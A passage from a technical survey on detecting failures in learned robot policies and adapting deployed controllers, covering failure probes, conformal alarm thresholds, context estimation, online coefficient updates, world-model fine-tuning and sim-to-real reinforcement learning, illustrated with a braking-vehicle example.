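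In simulated tests where most failures were of this steady kind, STAC alone detected 44% of them. Sentinel detected 93%, with a 7% increase in the false-alarm rate. Agia also tested a real mobile robot that pushes a chair into place, in 10 successful and 10 failed runs. STAC detected 8 of the failures, GPT-4o detected 9, and Sentinel detected all 10 with one false alarm. Its first alarm came after 9.6 s on average. With only 10 failures in the test, the true share of failures Sentinel misses could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

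A probe is a small model that predicts failure from the policy's internal values. An earlier probe, SAFE, learned from runs labelled only as successes or failures, and it treated every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the part where the robot was still doing well. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use the same labels differently. Let s_t be the probe's failure score at time t. Training compares a failed run with a successful one through the loss

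max(0, m − max_t s_t(failed) + max_t s_t(successful)),

which is zero only when the highest score in the failed run exceeds the highest in the successful run by at least the margin m. The loss doesn't specify when the high score should occur. A second loss finds the sharpest rise in the score during each failed run and pushes the average score after it above the average before it.

Park and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that raise an alarm and the share of successes that don't, so chance gives 50%. On LIBERO tasks that the probe had not trained on, its balanced accuracy was 83.4% for OpenVLA and 89.2% for π0. On VLABench, another simulated benchmark, it was 71.3% for π0.5. The probe took 0.001 s per step, whereas a vision-language monitor took 2.3 s and was less accurate (71.2% against 84.3%, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar tasks). That monitor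 raised an alarm if it judged any single frame a failure, and it had no calibrated threshold, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a more carefully designed one could do.

In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to predict failure before the robot acts. They train a detector on camera images from successful and failed runs. They then train a second network to predict the detector's internal values after the robot carries out its planned actions, and use the detector to score that prediction. ReAP raises an alarm if the current or predicted score is too high. When the researchers gave the predictor a plan from another run of the same task, its balanced accuracy fell from 76.4% to 66.5%, so it does use the planned actions. Prediction adds about 14 ms to the 67 ms that π0.5 needs for each decision.

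| Detector | Policy and test | Balanced accuracy | Average time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Diffusion policy, real chair | 95.0% | 9.6 s |
| PFD | π0.5, LIBERO-PRO | 76.0% | 56% of the way through the run |
| ReAP | π0.5, eight RoboTwin tasks | 78.5% | 31% of the way through |
| ReAP | OpenVLA, LIBERO | 77.0% | 33% of the way through |

The rows are not directly comparable because PFD's alarm time covers only the failures it detected, while ReAP's counts a missed failure as 100%. The ReAP results also average over thresholds that allow false-alarm rates of up to 25%, and looser thresholds give earlier alarms. A detector can raise early alarms without being accurate. In the ReAP tests, another method, Diff-DAgger, raised its first alarm 16% of the way through failed π0 runs on average, but its balanced accuracy was only 53.1%, where chance is 50%.

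To judge whether an alarm is early, we need to know when the failure began. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) reviewed 500 runs for each of three policies and marked when the robot first clearly deviated from its task. They trained a probe in two stages, first on signs of trouble in the planned actions and then on these marks for the small share of runs where the probe was least certain. At the probe's most accurate threshold, the first alarm came slightly before the average marked onset. For π0 on unfamiliar tasks, the probe classified individual moments with an AUROC of 0.905, compared with 0.766 for the better version of SAFE. For OpenVLA, FailureSpot did no better than SAFE on unfamiliar tasks.

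Their results also show a limit of monitoring planned actions. A probe for π0 trained only on the inconsistency and size of the planned actions had an AUROC of 0.34, worse than chance. Ma and colleagues observed that π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, and successive plans for such a grasp agree closely.

### Setting the alarm level

Conformal prediction sets the threshold using successful runs alone. The engineer records the highest score that the monitor reached in each of n successful calibration runs and sorts these scores. For a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

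k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

With 99 runs and a target of 5%, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the alarm level is the 95th smallest score. If the next successful run happens under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only five of those places are above the 95th calibration score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

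A fleet that makes 1,000 normal runs a day can therefore expect up to about 50 false alarms a day. This figure is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With a particular set of 99 runs, the long-run rate could easily be anywhere from 1.7% to 10%, or 17 to 100 alarms a day. To guarantee an average of no more than five a day, she needs a target of 0.5% and at least 199 calibration runs, because k can't be greater than n. Sentinel's chair test used 10 calibration runs, and with so few the rule can't guarantee a rate below 1/11, or about 9%.

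If she combines two detectors, each with a 5% target, and responds to an alarm from either, the false-alarm rate can reach 10%. She can give each a target of 2.5% instead. Many monitors let the threshold vary over the run because normal scores rise and fall as the task proceeds. Lee and Har keep it constant because a shift can make the robot work faster or slower, so the same moment in two runs may belong to different stages of the task.

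The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy it too, and would detect about 5% of failures.

### Alarms on harmless change

The argument about ranks assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration runs and the new run is equally probable. Deployment shift breaks this assumption. If the engineer calibrates the monitor in one building and uses it in another with different walls, successful runs in the second building may all score higher than the 99 calibration runs. As with the failure rates measured before deployment, the bound on the false-alarm rate grows with the largest ratio between two densities, in this case those of successful runs in deployment and in calibration. If that ratio is 10, a monitor calibrated for a 5% false-alarm rate could raise false alarms on up to 50% of successful runs.

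In one of Agia's simulated tests, two mobile robots close a box. When the size of the box changed, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that measured how closely the observations resembled the calibration runs raised false alarms on all of these successes, although Agia had set their thresholds at the 95th percentile of the calibration scores. STAC, with its threshold set the same way, raised false alarms on only 7% of the successes and detected 99% of the failures. The new box changed the observations a lot, but it made the planned actions erratic mostly in the runs that failed.

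*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, August 2026) addresses the problem by making the calibration runs more like deployment. It adds distracting objects to the scene, rewords the instruction, or does both, and then runs the unchanged policy again. It uses the new and original runs together to train a SAFE probe and to calibrate the probe's threshold.

The table gives their F1 scores, averaged over values of α from 0.1 to 0.9. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of failures that raise an alarm.

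| Method | π0, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every run | 0.527 | 0.831 | 0.732 | 0.765 |
| SAFE | 0.713 | 0.859 | 0.409 | 0.748 |
| Altered runs in training only | 0.752 | 0.869 | 0.584 | 0.811 |
| Altered runs in calibration only | 0.737 | 0.863 | 0.448 | 0.753 |
| SAFECAST (both) | 0.753 | 0.873 | 0.541 | 0.805 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four settings. On the real arm with π0, however, most runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have had a higher F1 than any of the detectors. Such an alarm is useless in practice, so F1 alone is a poor basis for choosing a monitor. The average F1 also includes values of α that few engineers would accept, such as 0.9. At α = 0.1, SAFECAST raised the F1 for π0 on the real arm from 0.169 to 0.303, which is still low.

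By this measure, changing the training data helped more than changing the calibration data. Better calibration can correct a threshold, but it can't make a probe separate successes from failures if their scores overlap. More variety did not always help. When the researchers pooled all their altered runs, including those with changed lighting and table texture, the detector generally did worse than with distracting objects and reworded instructions alone.

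Rajaprakash and colleagues say the method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary shift. The method also depends on the engineer anticipating the change. For the braking vehicle, she should calibrate on successful runs in halls with different walls and lighting, and on slippery floors at speeds low enough for the policy to stop the vehicle.

### Silence when the new feature is missing

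If a policy's earlier layers remove information about grip, neither its later layers nor a detector that reads their values can respond to it. Evidence is still needed on whether large policies remove such features.

Samanta and colleagues found that training could remove almost all trace of a feature from tiny networks. This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a robot policy.

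The evidence from robots is indirect. In one LIBERO-PRO suite, Lee and Har moved the objects, and the policy succeeded in only 21% of runs. All five detectors did badly, with AUROCs between 0.369 and 0.640, as we would expect if the policy's internal values hardly reflected the new positions. But when they moved the objects in another suite, PFD had an AUROC of 0.961, so the policy does not ignore position in general. The poor results could also have come from weak detectors. To find out, researchers would have to try to predict the objects' positions from the internal values.

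Liu and colleagues plotted OpenVLA's internal values in two dimensions and found little separation between successful and failed runs, whereas their own detector's values separated them more clearly. This does not show that OpenVLA lacked the information, because Park and colleagues' probe reached over 80% balanced accuracy using OpenVLA's internal values on the same benchmark. A two-dimensional plot shows only the directions in which the values vary most, and the useful signal may lie in other directions.

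An engineer can test her controller for this blind spot by comparing a detector trained on the policy's internal values with one trained on the full sensor record, as she did when looking for a layer that discards grip. None of the evaluations above includes this comparison for a feature that training had removed, so the blind spot is still an inference for large robot policies.

A detector may also respond too late. Once the vehicle is braking on the slippery floor, a detector that reads only speed and distance can recognise unfamiliar combinations of the two, but half a second after braking begins, the vehicle has 3.4 m left and needs 12 m to stop. The engineer should therefore have at least one detector that doesn't depend on the policy's internal values, such as the comparison of predicted and measured deceleration. ReAP's image detector is also separate from the policy, but it can't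 detect low grip if the slippery floor looks the same as the dry one.

### What to do when there is an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on how much time is left and on the consequences of a false alarm. Many evaluations test only the alarm, not the response. In ReAP's tests on a real robot, for example, the monitor recorded alarms without changing what the robot did, so the results measure how good the warnings were, not how many failures they prevented.

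Stopping the machine when the alarm goes off works for the braking vehicle if the alarm comes at least 17.0 m before the obstacle, which is the stopping distance from 10 m/s on the slippery floor. But a drone would fall if it switched off its motors in the air, and an arm that lets go of its load may cause the accident that stopping was meant to avoid.

The vehicle can **slow down** when the detector raises an alarm. At 6 m/s, the policy that brakes 8 m from an obstacle is safe even at a grip of 0.3. Slowing from 10 to 6 m/s on a floor with that grip takes 10.9 m, so the vehicle has to start slowing at least 18.9 m before the obstacle. A false alarm causes little delay. Covering 100 m at 6 m/s instead of 10 adds 6.7 s, so 50 such alarms a day add less than six minutes.

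The vehicle could hand over to a simpler controller that assumes the lowest plausible grip, μ_min, and brakes fully once the remaining distance falls to v²/(2μ_min g) plus a safety margin. This controller uses only speed and distance, so it doesn't rely on floor stripes as the learned policy does. It should also have its own distance sensor, because a camera fault could otherwise disable both controllers. The handover has to happen while the simpler controller can still stop the vehicle. With 12 m left at 10 m/s on a floor with a grip of 0.3, no controller can stop it in time.

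A controller that detects a shift can ask a person for help. If the person takes 5 s to respond, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels 50 m in that time, so it should slow down or stop before asking. False alarms also take up the operator's time. Suppose that each day has 1,000 normal runs and 10 that would fail. If the monitor detects nine of the 10 and raises 50 false alarms, only 15% of its alarms are real. At two minutes per alarm, the operator spends about two hours a day checking them and may start to dismiss them without looking.

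The engineer can combine these responses. On the first alarm, the vehicle slows down and tests its brakes while it still has room. If the speed falls as it should on a dry floor, the vehicle continues at the lower speed until the score has stayed normal for a while. If it doesn't, the vehicle stops, calls the operator, and sends the measured deceleration and the camera image. Repeated alarms from the same hall are a reason to lower the speed limit there until the engineer has changed the controller.

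## Adjusting the parameters of a deployed controller

Once the vehicle has braked fully and slowed at only 2.94 m/s², the engineer can divide that deceleration by gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s², to get a grip of 0.3. At 10 m/s, this moves the braking point from 6.4 m to 17.0 m before the obstacle. If the controller is a formula, the engineer only has to replace one number. A learned policy usually has no single parameter for grip, so an engineer who wants it to adapt in service has to decide which of its parameters may change. Changing more of them can correct more kinds of error, but it takes more data and can do more damage.

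| What changes | Data needed in service | Time to adapt | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An estimate of the hidden context | Recent observations and actions | Under a second | The condition is outside the training range |
| A few coefficients on fixed features | Measured prediction errors | Updates at every control step | The features can't express the change |
| The visual encoder | Successive observations and the actions between them | Updates at every control step | The update helps its own objective but not the task |
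| The dynamics part of a world model | Real runs without rewards | 15–30 minutes | The frozen parts are wrong too |
| The whole policy | Real runs with rewards | About 10–35 minutes in small experiments | Wrong value estimates make the policy worse |

### Estimating hidden context while the weights stay fixed

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, trained a four-legged robot to estimate its context as it walks. RMA stands for Rapid Motor Adaptation, and its training has two stages, both in simulation. In the first, an encoder E compresses 17 numbers describing the conditions c, such as friction and payload, into eight numbers z. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together:

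z = E(c), a = π(x, a_prev, z),

where x is the robot's state and a_prev its previous action. Nobody can supply c on the real robot, so the second stage trains an estimator to predict z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover 0.5 s. It minimises ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is the estimate. As in DAgger, the simulated robot walks using the estimator's own guesses while the simulator supplies the right answers, so the training data include the stumbles that bad guesses cause.

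On the real robot, all the weights stay fixed. The estimator updates ẑ ten times a second, and the policy chooses an action 100 times a second, using the latest value. The estimator doesn't have to distinguish between conditions that require the same action. For the braking vehicle, worn tyres and a wet floor could share one value of z if they lengthened the stopping distance equally.

The robot, a Unitree A1, completed every trial on sand, mud and tall grass, 80% of trials across piles of cement and pebbles, and 70% down steps on a hiking trail. The simulator contained no stairs, vegetation or sinking ground. Kumar and colleagues still say that the training conditions should cover what the robot will encounter, and they varied friction coefficients from 0.05 to 4.5 and payloads from 0 to 6 kg. The unfamiliar ground may have affected the legs much as some of those combinations did. If every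 simulated floor had the same grip, nothing in training would make z represent grip, and the estimator could not add it later.

A short history works better for walking than for braking. Suppose the vehicle used a 0.5 s history and tested its brakes for 0.2 s, starting 25 m from an obstacle. The test would have dropped out of the history by the time the vehicle was about 18 m away, just before it needed the result.

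RMA's policy also never learns to make the test, for the same reason that a teacher with privileged information doesn't. When the history contains no braking, an estimator trained on squared error predicts an average. If z were the stopping distance and one simulated floor in five were slippery, that average would be 8.5 m. On a slippery floor, the vehicle would start braking 8.5 m from the obstacle and hit it at 7.1 m/s, however quickly the estimate improved afterwards.

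*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) merges the two training stages. One policy receives the true context and learns from rewards. A second receives only the history, learns to reproduce the first policy's z, and regularly copies the first policy's action layers. The second policy chooses the actions during training, so its estimation errors show up before deployment. However, its action layers still come from a policy that was given the context and so had no need to take actions to test for it.

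The researchers trained the policies on about 400 cars in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and held out the 100 or so most unusual ones. The table gives the share of the held-out cars with which each policy completed a lap, averaged over three training runs.

| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 98.1% | 89.0% | 100% |
| RMA | 97.1% | 78.0% | 100% |
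| History, but no true context in training | 92.6% | 86.7% | 99.3% |
| Current observation only | 95.2% | 81.9% | 100% |
| True context in training and in service | 90.9% | 89.6% | 85.3% |

The policy that received a correct description of every car did worse than SPARC on two of the three tracks. Grooten and colleagues suggest that this was because it had no history. It may also not have learned how to respond to unfamiliar descriptions. RMA's low score on the Nürburgring shows that a context estimate doesn't always help. The researchers think RMA's estimator can overfit to the single version of the first policy that it learns to match, whereas SPARC's learns to match a series of versions.

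Simpler policies were slightly faster than SPARC on Catalunya. After a game update changed the physics, SPARC, without retraining, failed to finish with fewer than 5% of the unusual cars on Grand Valley. The policy given each car's description failed with about 10%, and that description did not include the new physics. All of these results come from simulation.

### Updating a few coefficients on fixed features

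If the true condition lies between or beyond the training conditions, a controller may do better by fitting coefficients to what it measures. Suppose the vehicle's model predicts deceleration as θug, where θ is its estimate of grip and u is 1 with the brakes fully on and 0 with them off. After measuring a deceleration d, it updates

θ ← θ + ηu(d/g − θu).

With a step size η of 0.5, four measurements during full braking on the slippery floor move θ from 0.8 to 0.55, 0.43, 0.36 and 0.33. At ten measurements a second, this takes 0.4 s. A step size of 1 would reach 0.3 after one measurement but would also copy all the sensor noise into the estimate. While u is 0, θ doesn't change.

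This update assumes that low grip is the only cause of weak braking. If the brakes respond 0.2 s late on a dry floor, the first two measurements show no deceleration, and θ falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The model has no term for delay, so the update treats the delay as low grip. Adjusting coefficients can't correct this error; the engineer has to add a delay term to the model.

O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, let a neural network supply the features. It computes a set of features φ(x) from a drone's velocity, attitude and motor commands, and the controller predicts the force of the air as

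f̂ = φ(x)â,

where â is a short list of coefficients. The researchers trained the network on 12 minutes of flight in six wind conditions. During training, a second network tried to identify the wind from the features, and the first learned to prevent this, so that information about the wind would end up in the coefficients. Gerigk and colleagues used a similar adversarial classifier against camera shortcuts.

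In flight, the network stays fixed and only â changes. The controller updates â using both the error in the predicted force and the drone's deviation from its planned path. In winds of up to 12.1 m/s, the average tracking error was 66% lower than with a nonlinear controller that did not adapt, and 42% and 35% lower than with two adaptive controllers that estimated the force directly. Those two have to filter noisy measurements, so their estimates lag behind the actual force. When a drone turns in a steady wind, the force changes immediately, but the correct coefficients may stay the same. If the features already describe the effect of turning, the controller can predict the new force without waiting for more measurements.

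O'Connell and colleagues note that updating an entire network on board at the speed of a drone's control loop, about 100 times a second, is still impractical. They prove that their adaptive controller is stable, within limits set by the remaining prediction error. The method assumes that different winds share features and differ only in the weight of each feature. A new wind can fit that assumption even if a different kind of disturbance doesn't.

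Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas (2026), in *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control*, avoid learning features from flight data. They approximate each component of the disturbance by a sum of 25 random waves:

ĥ(s) = (1/25) Σᵢ αᵢ cos(σwᵢ·s + bᵢ).

Here, s contains the drone's velocity, attitude, thrust and commanded rotation. The researchers draw wᵢ and bᵢ at random and keep them fixed. The coefficients αᵢ set the size of each wave, and σ sets how rapidly the waves vary with s. At every control step, the method compares the drone's measured next state with the prediction of a disturbance-free model. The difference h is the disturbance, and a gradient step on α and σ reduces ‖h − ĥ‖². The policy receives the updated α and σ as inputs while its weights stay fixed. Training the policy in simulation, with random α and σ, took 50 seconds on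 one graphics processor.

The table gives the drone's root-mean-square position error in centimetres. The simulated force varied as a sine wave and then became constant. The real tests used a small Crazyflie drone.

| Test | No updates | Update α | Update α and σ | Policy with an RMA estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing force, simulation | 36.5 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 14.2 |
| Flight over a box, real | 14.4 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
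| Changing wind, real | 10.8 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| Hanging payload, real | 15.2 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 7.2 |

Most of the gain came from updating the coefficients. Updating σ as well reduced errors on the real drone by a further 4–10%. The researchers used a smaller step size there to avoid reacting too strongly to noise, which probably explains part of the difference from simulation.

Changing σ lets the features themselves vary, but only as functions of s. When a drone flies low over a box, air trapped beneath it pushes it up. Height was not part of s, so the method could not learn that the push depends on height and had to readjust its coefficients whenever the drone reached or left the box. This worked at the speeds Zhou and colleagues tested, but including height in s would let the drone anticipate the change. They do not address what happens when the fitted values fall outside the range used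 to train the policy, and they give no guarantee of stability.

In *Control-Theoretic Techniques for Online Adaptation of Deep Neural Networks in Dynamical Systems*, Elkins and Fahimi (2024) update only the last layer of an ordinary network, and they state that the existing features must suit the changed system. They prove that the prediction error reaches zero in finite time, under conditions on how smoothly the target varies. The proof doesn't test the assumption about features, because half of each correction goes to the output's bias, a constant that doesn't depend on the features, and the algebra works for any features that aren't all zero. A model can therefore track the current measurement perfectly and still predict badly for a different speed or action. They ran their experiments in simulation.

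### Updating the visual encoder without a reward

A new camera or new lighting can change the features that a policy computes from images. *Self-supervised policy adaptation during deployment* (Hansen et al., 2021) describes a way to update the encoder, the part of the policy that computes these features, without rewards or human labels. During training in simulation, the encoder feeds two sets of later layers. One chooses actions, and the other uses the encoded images from before and after an action to predict which action the robot took. During deployment, the robot's own commands supply the correct answer, so the method can measure the prediction error and use it to update the encoder after every step.

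Hansen and Wang trained policies in one fixed simulated environment and ran them on a real robot arm with an uncalibrated camera. Some tests added a high-friction tablecloth or moving disco lights. They report that adaptation nearly restored the policies' success rate in simulation.

The update helps only if predicting actions and doing the task call for similar changes in the encoder. For a small step of size η, the change in the task loss is approximately

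−η ∇L_task · ∇L_self,

where L_self is the error in predicting the action. The task loss falls when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and rises when they point in opposite directions. Without a reward in service, the robot can't check which is happening. An engineer can check beforehand by changing the lighting or friction in simulation, where both gradients are available.

Full braking for 0.1 s reduces the vehicle's speed by 0.78 m/s on the dry floor but by only 0.29 m/s on the slippery one. A network trained on dry floors would mistake the smaller change for light braking. The update could train it to recognise full braking on both floors, but the objective does not require the vehicle to brake earlier. Because the action layers are fixed, the vehicle will respond correctly only if those layers already map the updated features to the right action. The method is better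 suited to cases where the images have changed but the right action for each situation has not.

### Updating only the dynamics of a world model

A world model is a network that predicts what will follow from a proposed sequence of actions. A planner can then compare many sequences before the robot moves. Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Distillation*, train such a model in simulation and update only one part of it on the real robot. Their method, SimDist, works as follows:

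1. An encoder E turns the latest observation o into internal values z.
2. A dynamics model predicts the next T values of z for each proposed action sequence, using a short history as well.
3. A reward model and a value model score the prediction as r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᵀv̂_T. The last term estimates all the reward after the planned sequence ends.
4. The planner gives more weight to sequences with higher scores and carries out the resulting action.

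On the real robot, the researchers freeze the encoder, the reward and value models, and the network that processes the history. They train the dynamics model to reduce

Σᵢ ‖ẑₜ₊ᵢ − E(oₜ₊ᵢ)‖²,

the difference between the values it predicted and those the encoder computed from what the robot then observed. This requires no reward measurements, and a failed run supplies useful training data too.

The researchers tested SimDist with 15–30 minutes of real data per task. A robot arm inserted a peg and screwed in a table leg, with 20 trials per evaluation. A four-legged Unitree Go2 walked over Teflon-covered slopes with slippery wrappings on its feet, and over memory foam, with 15 trials per surface. SimDist typically scored about twice as high as any other method they tested, and it improved steadily, while ordinary reinforcement learning often collapsed. On a slippery run held out of training,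 updating the model reduced its average prediction error from 0.076 to 0.019, and it predicted that the foot would slip where the original model had predicted firm contact.

The comparison on the arm doesn't isolate the benefit of freezing, because the standard reinforcement-learning methods were rewarded only for success, while SimDist's planner used detailed reward estimates from simulation. The Go2 comparison is fairer because all the methods used the same learned reward model.

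SimDist also needs simulated data that includes failures. Its training data combines an expert's actions, actions from partly trained policies, and random disturbances. Training on the same amount of expert data alone cut success in simulated peg insertion from 90% to 10%. The planner evaluates many bad actions as well as good ones, so the model has to predict the consequences of both.

Levy and colleagues argue that the frozen parts describe the task, which stays largely the same when the dynamics change. This is plausible for inserting a peg in a hole, where the robot's progress depends mostly on the positions of the two, but less so for braking, where the value of a state depends on grip. Suppose the value model was trained only on dry floors and the planner plans 1 s ahead. On the slippery floor, a perfectly corrected dynamics model predicts that 1 s of full braking from 10 m/s uses 8.5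 m and leaves a speed of 7.1 m/s. The frozen value model still assumes dry grip, with which the vehicle could stop from that speed in 3.2 m. The planner could therefore delay braking until the obstacle was 11.7 m away, and the vehicle would hit it at 5.6 m/s.

The error would disappear if the controller looked 3.4 s ahead, the full time a slippery stop takes, or if the original training had varied the grip and given the value model a way to distinguish the floors. An engineer who plans to freeze a value model should test it on the changed dynamics before relying on the updated predictions.

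### Continuing reinforcement learning on the real machine

If none of these partial updates can capture how the right actions have changed, the engineer can continue training the whole policy on the real machine. The usual methods have an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. The critic learns from stored experience by moving Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where r is the observed reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. The actor then changes to choose actions with a higher Q.

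A critic trained in simulation can be wrong on the real machine even in familiar states, because the same action has different consequences. Suppose the vehicle brakes at 8 m on the slippery floor and crashes. The critic lowers its estimate for braking at 8 m, but its estimate for 7 m may still be high because the vehicle hasn't braked there on this floor. The actor may then switch to 7 m, and the vehicle will crash at a higher speed. Each bad update sends the machine into states where the critic's estimates rest on even less reliable experience.

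As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, call this a downward spiral. They studied it in more than 100 real training runs on three machines: an arm that lifts a cube using camera images, a four-legged robot that follows speed commands, and a model race car that parks. Their analysis compares the actor's new parameters θ with θ*, the parameters it would have got from a critic that had finished adjusting to the stored data. To a local approximation,

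‖θ − θ*‖ ≤ β‖C‖qᴹ‖e‖.

Here e is the critic's error before its updates, q is the factor by which each critic update multiplies that error, M is the number of critic updates per actor update, β is the actor's learning rate, and C is how strongly the critic affects the actor. If q is 0.9, one critic update leaves 90% of the error and 20 updates leave about 12%.

On all three machines, updating the actor after every critic update made training unstable, and performance did not improve. Updating the actor once per 20 critic updates, with a lower learning rate, improved performance reliably. The arm reached an almost perfect success rate in about ten minutes, including resets and data transfer.

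Even with many updates, a critic can only fit the data it has. The researchers therefore also examined what to keep in storage:

- **Earlier data.** They began by drawing half of each training batch from earlier runs and half from the current one, then gradually moved to current data only. Keeping data from previous real runs improved learning on every machine. Simulated data also steadied the critic at first, but their share has to shrink because they describe the wrong dynamics.
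- **A warm start.** When earlier data aren't available, the policy can run unchanged for a while before learning begins. The researchers collected 1,250 transitions on the car and 5,000 on each of the other machines. The warm start made training more stable on the car and the four-legged robot, but the arm learned well without it.

Levy and colleagues saw reinforcement learning collapse on real robots, and this study suggests that some such collapses come from the training settings. Neither study compares this recipe with SimDist on the same tasks, so it is unclear which an engineer should prefer when both are possible. Full reinforcement learning needs measured rewards, and a person still had to reset the machines between episodes. Full reinforcement learning assumes less about existing features because it can change every layer, but it can't supply a missing sensor or memory that the network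 lacks.

The engineer also has to let the vehicle fail. The engineer can mark a virtual obstacle on the floor, with at least 9 m of clear space, plus a margin, behind it. If the vehicle brakes 8 m before the mark on the slippery floor, it overshoots and receives a low reward without hitting anything.

### Starting to learn when predictions fail

A monitor can start this training automatically. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) uses DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains its policy mostly on runs simulated by a world model. After deployment, the system predicts the next 15 observations and rewards and later compares these predictions with what happened. If the average error for either observations or rewards moves more than three standard deviations from its recent mean,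 the system starts training the world model and the policy on new data. It stops when the errors, the reward and several training losses have settled.

The researchers moved a policy from simulation to a one-tenth-scale model car. The observation error rose immediately, and the car drove jerkily and crashed. Its behaviour became stable after about eight minutes of training, but the policy needed about 40,000 steps (about 33 minutes) to reach a reward close to that in simulation. In nine simulated runs of a walking robot with a weakened leg, the gait took about four minutes on average to stabilise. The researchers also show a run that never settled, which the system eventually abandoned.

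The researchers then put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip. The reward fell by about 20% as the car sometimes spun in corners, and the policy learned to drive slightly more slowly. The error in the car's rate of turn rose sharply, but the average observation error hardly changed. Averaging can hide a rise in one reading's error. With 20 independent readings whose errors normally vary by the same amount, one reading's error has to rise by more than 13 of its own standard deviations to move the average by three of the average's standard deviations. Checking each reading separately would detect the change sooner but would also cause more false alarms.

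The system discards data from before the change so that outdated experience doesn't slow adaptation. This suits permanent changes, such as a worn part. A vehicle that moves between wet and dry halls all day would keep forgetting and relearning, so estimating the context is a better choice for it. Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that the robot must make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. The alarm should therefore first reduce the vehicle's speed, and training should begin only where failures are harmless.

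### Actions that reveal the change

Adaptation depends on persistent excitation, which means that the machine's motion must keep providing information about every coefficient the controller has to estimate. A walking robot's normal motion meets much of this requirement because the robot pushes on the ground at every step. A vehicle's controller gets no information about grip until the vehicle brakes, so the vehicle has to brake when it otherwise would not.

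To distinguish a floor with a grip of 0.3 from one with 0.8, the vehicle has to request a deceleration of more than 2.94 m/s², the most the slippery floor can provide. If it requests only 2 m/s², both floors can provide it and the measurements are the same. In this simple model, the deceleration under full braking doesn't depend on speed, so the vehicle can enter each hall at 5 m/s, brake fully for 0.2 s and speed up if the grip is good. If the floor is slippery, it can still stop in about 4.2 m.

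A longer test measures grip more accurately. If each speed reading has a typical error of 0.05 m/s, a 0.2 s test measures grip with a typical error of 0.036. When the estimate is 0.3, the true grip could easily be 0.264, and stopping from 10 m/s would then take 19.3 m instead of 17.0 m. Doubling the length of the test halves the error, which reduces the 19.3 m to 18.1 m.

A controller needs varied motion to estimate several unknowns at once. A drone that hovers in place can't distinguish a heavier payload from a steady downdraught, because both push it down with a constant force. O'Connell and colleagues point out that a smaller set of features needs less varied motion, and that disturbing the planned path to gain information worsens tracking. If the motion varies too little, sensor noise can slowly shift coefficients that the data don't constrain, until a sudden manoeuvre exposes the error.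 Zhou and colleagues warn of this "bursting", although they did not observe it in their experiments.

The vehicle should assume a grip of 0.3 until a test shows otherwise. If the test shows more grip, the vehicle can brake later, but only on the floor it has tested. If there could be wet patches between the test site and the obstacle, it should keep the 17.0 m braking point or drive more slowly, however accurate the measurement was.

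## Changing the model's structure

A brake test at 5 m/s is a safe way to measure grip in an unfamiliar hall, but it is misleading if grip depends on speed. Suppose that on one floor the grip falls as the vehicle goes faster:

μ(v) = 0.6 − 0.03v.

The test at 5 m/s gives a grip of 0.45. A model with one constant value for grip then predicts that the vehicle can stop from 15 m/s in 225/(2 × 9.81 × 0.45), or 25.5 m. The true distance is

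∫₀¹⁵ v dv / [g(0.6 − 0.03v)] = 43.2 m.

If the vehicle starts braking 25.5 m before an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at 11.2 m/s.

This model needs a term that contains speed, because updating the constant can't repair it. When the vehicle brakes at 15 m/s, the first measurement gives a grip of 0.15, from which the model predicts a 76.5 m stop. The estimate rises as the vehicle slows and is back to 0.45 at 5 m/s. A constant of 0.265 would correctly predict the stop from 15 m/s, but from 5 m/s it predicts 4.8 m, and the vehicle stops in 2.6 m.

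### A pattern in the errors

The engineer can find the missing term by checking how the model's errors vary with speed. Measured grip minus the model's constant 0.45 is +0.09 at 2 m/s, zero at 5 m/s, −0.09 at 8 m/s and −0.18 at 11 m/s. The error falls by 0.03 for every extra metre per second, so the missing speed term has a coefficient of −0.03. If the constant were just too high, the errors would all be about the same, and sensor noise would produce errors without a trend.

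She should collect these errors on a single floor. If the vehicle drives fast only in the hall with the smoothest floor, she can't tell whether speed or floor explains the errors. One full stop from 15 m/s in an empty area takes 4.7 s and passes through every lower speed, giving 47 readings at ten a second. She should also plot the errors against payload, temperature and anything else the vehicle records, then check any trend on new runs, because at a 5% significance level about one in 20 irrelevant quantities will show a trend by chance.

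### Choosing terms from a library

Sparse regression automates this search. The engineer writes down a library of candidate terms, such as 1, v, v² and payload, and the method looks for a small set of them that explains the measurements. The best-known version is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which models the rate of change of the state as

ẋ ≈ Θ(x)ξ,

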